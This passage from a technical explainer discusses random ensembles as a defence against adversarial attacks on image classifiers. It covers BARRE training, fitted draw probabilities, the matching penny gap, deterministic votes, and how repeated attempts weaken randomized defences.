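| Fool only the second member | 15% | 50% |
| Fool neither | 35% | 100% |

The first member alone has 50% robust accuracy, the second has 40%, and a fair draw has 55%. In general, a draw can beat the better member exactly when the share in the first row is larger than the difference between the two members' robust accuracies, and a fair draw is then best. Here the share is 20% and the difference is 10 percentage points. The expected accuracy changes linearly as the first member's probability goes from zero to one half, and again from one half to one, so the maximum must lie at zero, one half or one.

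BAT's second network has no robustness of its own, which makes the condition very hard to meet. For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, the two networks differ in robust accuracy by 45.66 points, so the first row would have to contain more than 84% of the images on which an attacker can fool the first network.

With three members, one of ten sets of probabilities is always optimal. These are any member alone, an equal draw between any two, an equal draw among all three, and a draw that picks one member half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag use an algorithm that attacks the ensemble at its current probabilities, measures each member's error on the attacked images, and shifts probability towards the members with fewer errors. It repeats this with smaller and smaller shifts and keeps the best probabilities it finds. The algorithm resembles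 the search for min-max weights in an averaged vote, and it reaches the optimum if the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

They also prove that drawing one member at random is never less robust than using the ensemble's least robust member, which averaging logits does not guarantee. Suppose attackers can fool one member on half the images and another member on the other half, and the fooled member is always confident enough to determine the averaged prediction. Averaging then fails on every image, while a random draw fails on half.

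The BARRE training method adds networks one at a time and trains each on attacks against the whole random ensemble. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent under the ARC attack, with a perturbation size of 8/255, when one network is picked at random from five ResNet-20s, five MobileNets (a small, fast design) or four ResNet-18s.

| Network | One network | Draw from networks trained separately | Draw from BARRE networks |
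|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

Random ensembles can thus improve on one network under a suitable attack. Most of the gain comes from picking at random among separately trained robust networks, and BARRE adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. The gains are far below the theoretical limit. If an attacker could fool each of four members on the same 51.28% of images (the single ResNet-18's error), but could never fool more than one member with the same perturbation, picking each member with equal probability would give an expected accuracy of 87%.

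The study also compares fitted and equal probabilities for the same members, which Dbouk and Shanbhag had trained with MRBoost. Fitting raised accuracy under ARC from 48.05% to 48.91% for the MobileNets on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 25.65% for the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, but made no difference for the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The MobileNet gain came from dropping the last of the five members, since the other four were still picked with equal probability.

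The main advantage of drawing one classifier is speed. Averaging four ResNet-18s trained with MRBoost gave 52.15% robust accuracy, while drawing one of four BARRE networks gave 52.13% with a quarter of the computation. The averaged ensemble was more accurate on clean images, at 85.07% compared with 83.54%.

### When a fixed rule can match a draw

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) extended the two-member condition to any random mixture of classifiers. For each image, they add up the probabilities of all the members that an attacker could fool separately, then subtract the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which a predictable player loses.

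The mixture's expected error equals the members' average error minus the average gap. In the five-group example, the gap is 0.5 for images in the first row and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.10. The members' average error is 0.55, so the mixture's expected error is 0.45. If the average gap is zero, a mixture with those probabilities cannot have a lower expected error than the best member.

With only two classes, such as cat and dog, some deterministic weighted vote is always at least as robust as a given random ensemble. The vote answers "cat" when the total weight of the members that answer "cat" exceeds a threshold, which need not be one half. Suppose 60% of the images show cats, and an attacker can fool either of two members on every image but never both at once. Picking either member with equal probability gives the right answer half the time. Answering "cat" if either member does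 is right on every cat and wrong on every dog, so it is right 60% of the time. Some threshold always does at least as well as the random pick because the pick's error equals the average error over all possible thresholds. The vote has to run every member, though, so a random pick can still be preferable when computation is limited.

This result does not carry over to three or more classes. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three images, a cat, a dog and a frog, into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must choose one label for each of the three shared pictures. An image is safe only if both of its shared pictures get its label, so at most one of the three is safe. Suppose one member of an ensemble labels the cat–dog, dog–frog and frog–cat pictures as cat, dog and frog, while another labels them as dog, frog and cat. Whichever image a shared picture came from,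 exactly one member labels it correctly. Picking either member with equal probability is therefore right half the time, compared with at most a third for any deterministic classifier.

The example requires images of different classes to lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that if two classes are further apart than this, some deterministic classifier makes no errors even under attack. Randomness can then help only because the networks people train in practice do not reach this standard. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes and conclude that randomization can play a crucial role there.

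### Repeated attempts

Expected robust accuracy measures the average result of one attempt per image. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may need only one success and may have many attempts. If the draws are independent and each attempt has probability $p$ of being labelled correctly, the chance that all $N$ attempts are labelled correctly is $p^N$. At $p = 0.5$, this is 12.5% for three attempts and about 0.1% for ten.

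In the five-group example, a fair draw has 55% accuracy against one attempt, compared with 50% for the better member. Against two attempts, the draw's accuracy falls to 45%, which is below the better member's. The better member stays at 50% because its answer to a given image never changes. The draw's accuracy falls to 40% against three attempts, and with unlimited attempts it approaches 35%, the share of images on which the attacker can fool neither member.

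Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". The attacker only has to resubmit the same image and read the label. They demonstrated it on randomized smoothing, where accuracy fell with repeated attempts even when each prediction used 100 noisy copies. A version that reused the same noise for every prediction did not have this weakness. It was also about as robust to PGD when both versions used five or more noisy copies, so the defence did not depend on fresh randomness.

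Fixing the draw does not protect a random ensemble, because it leaves the attacker a single classifier to target. The defender could store the draw for each image, so that resubmitting the same image gives the same answer, but the attacker could get a new draw by changing one colour value by a single step. Limiting the number of attempts would help, provided the attacker cannot spread them over several accounts.
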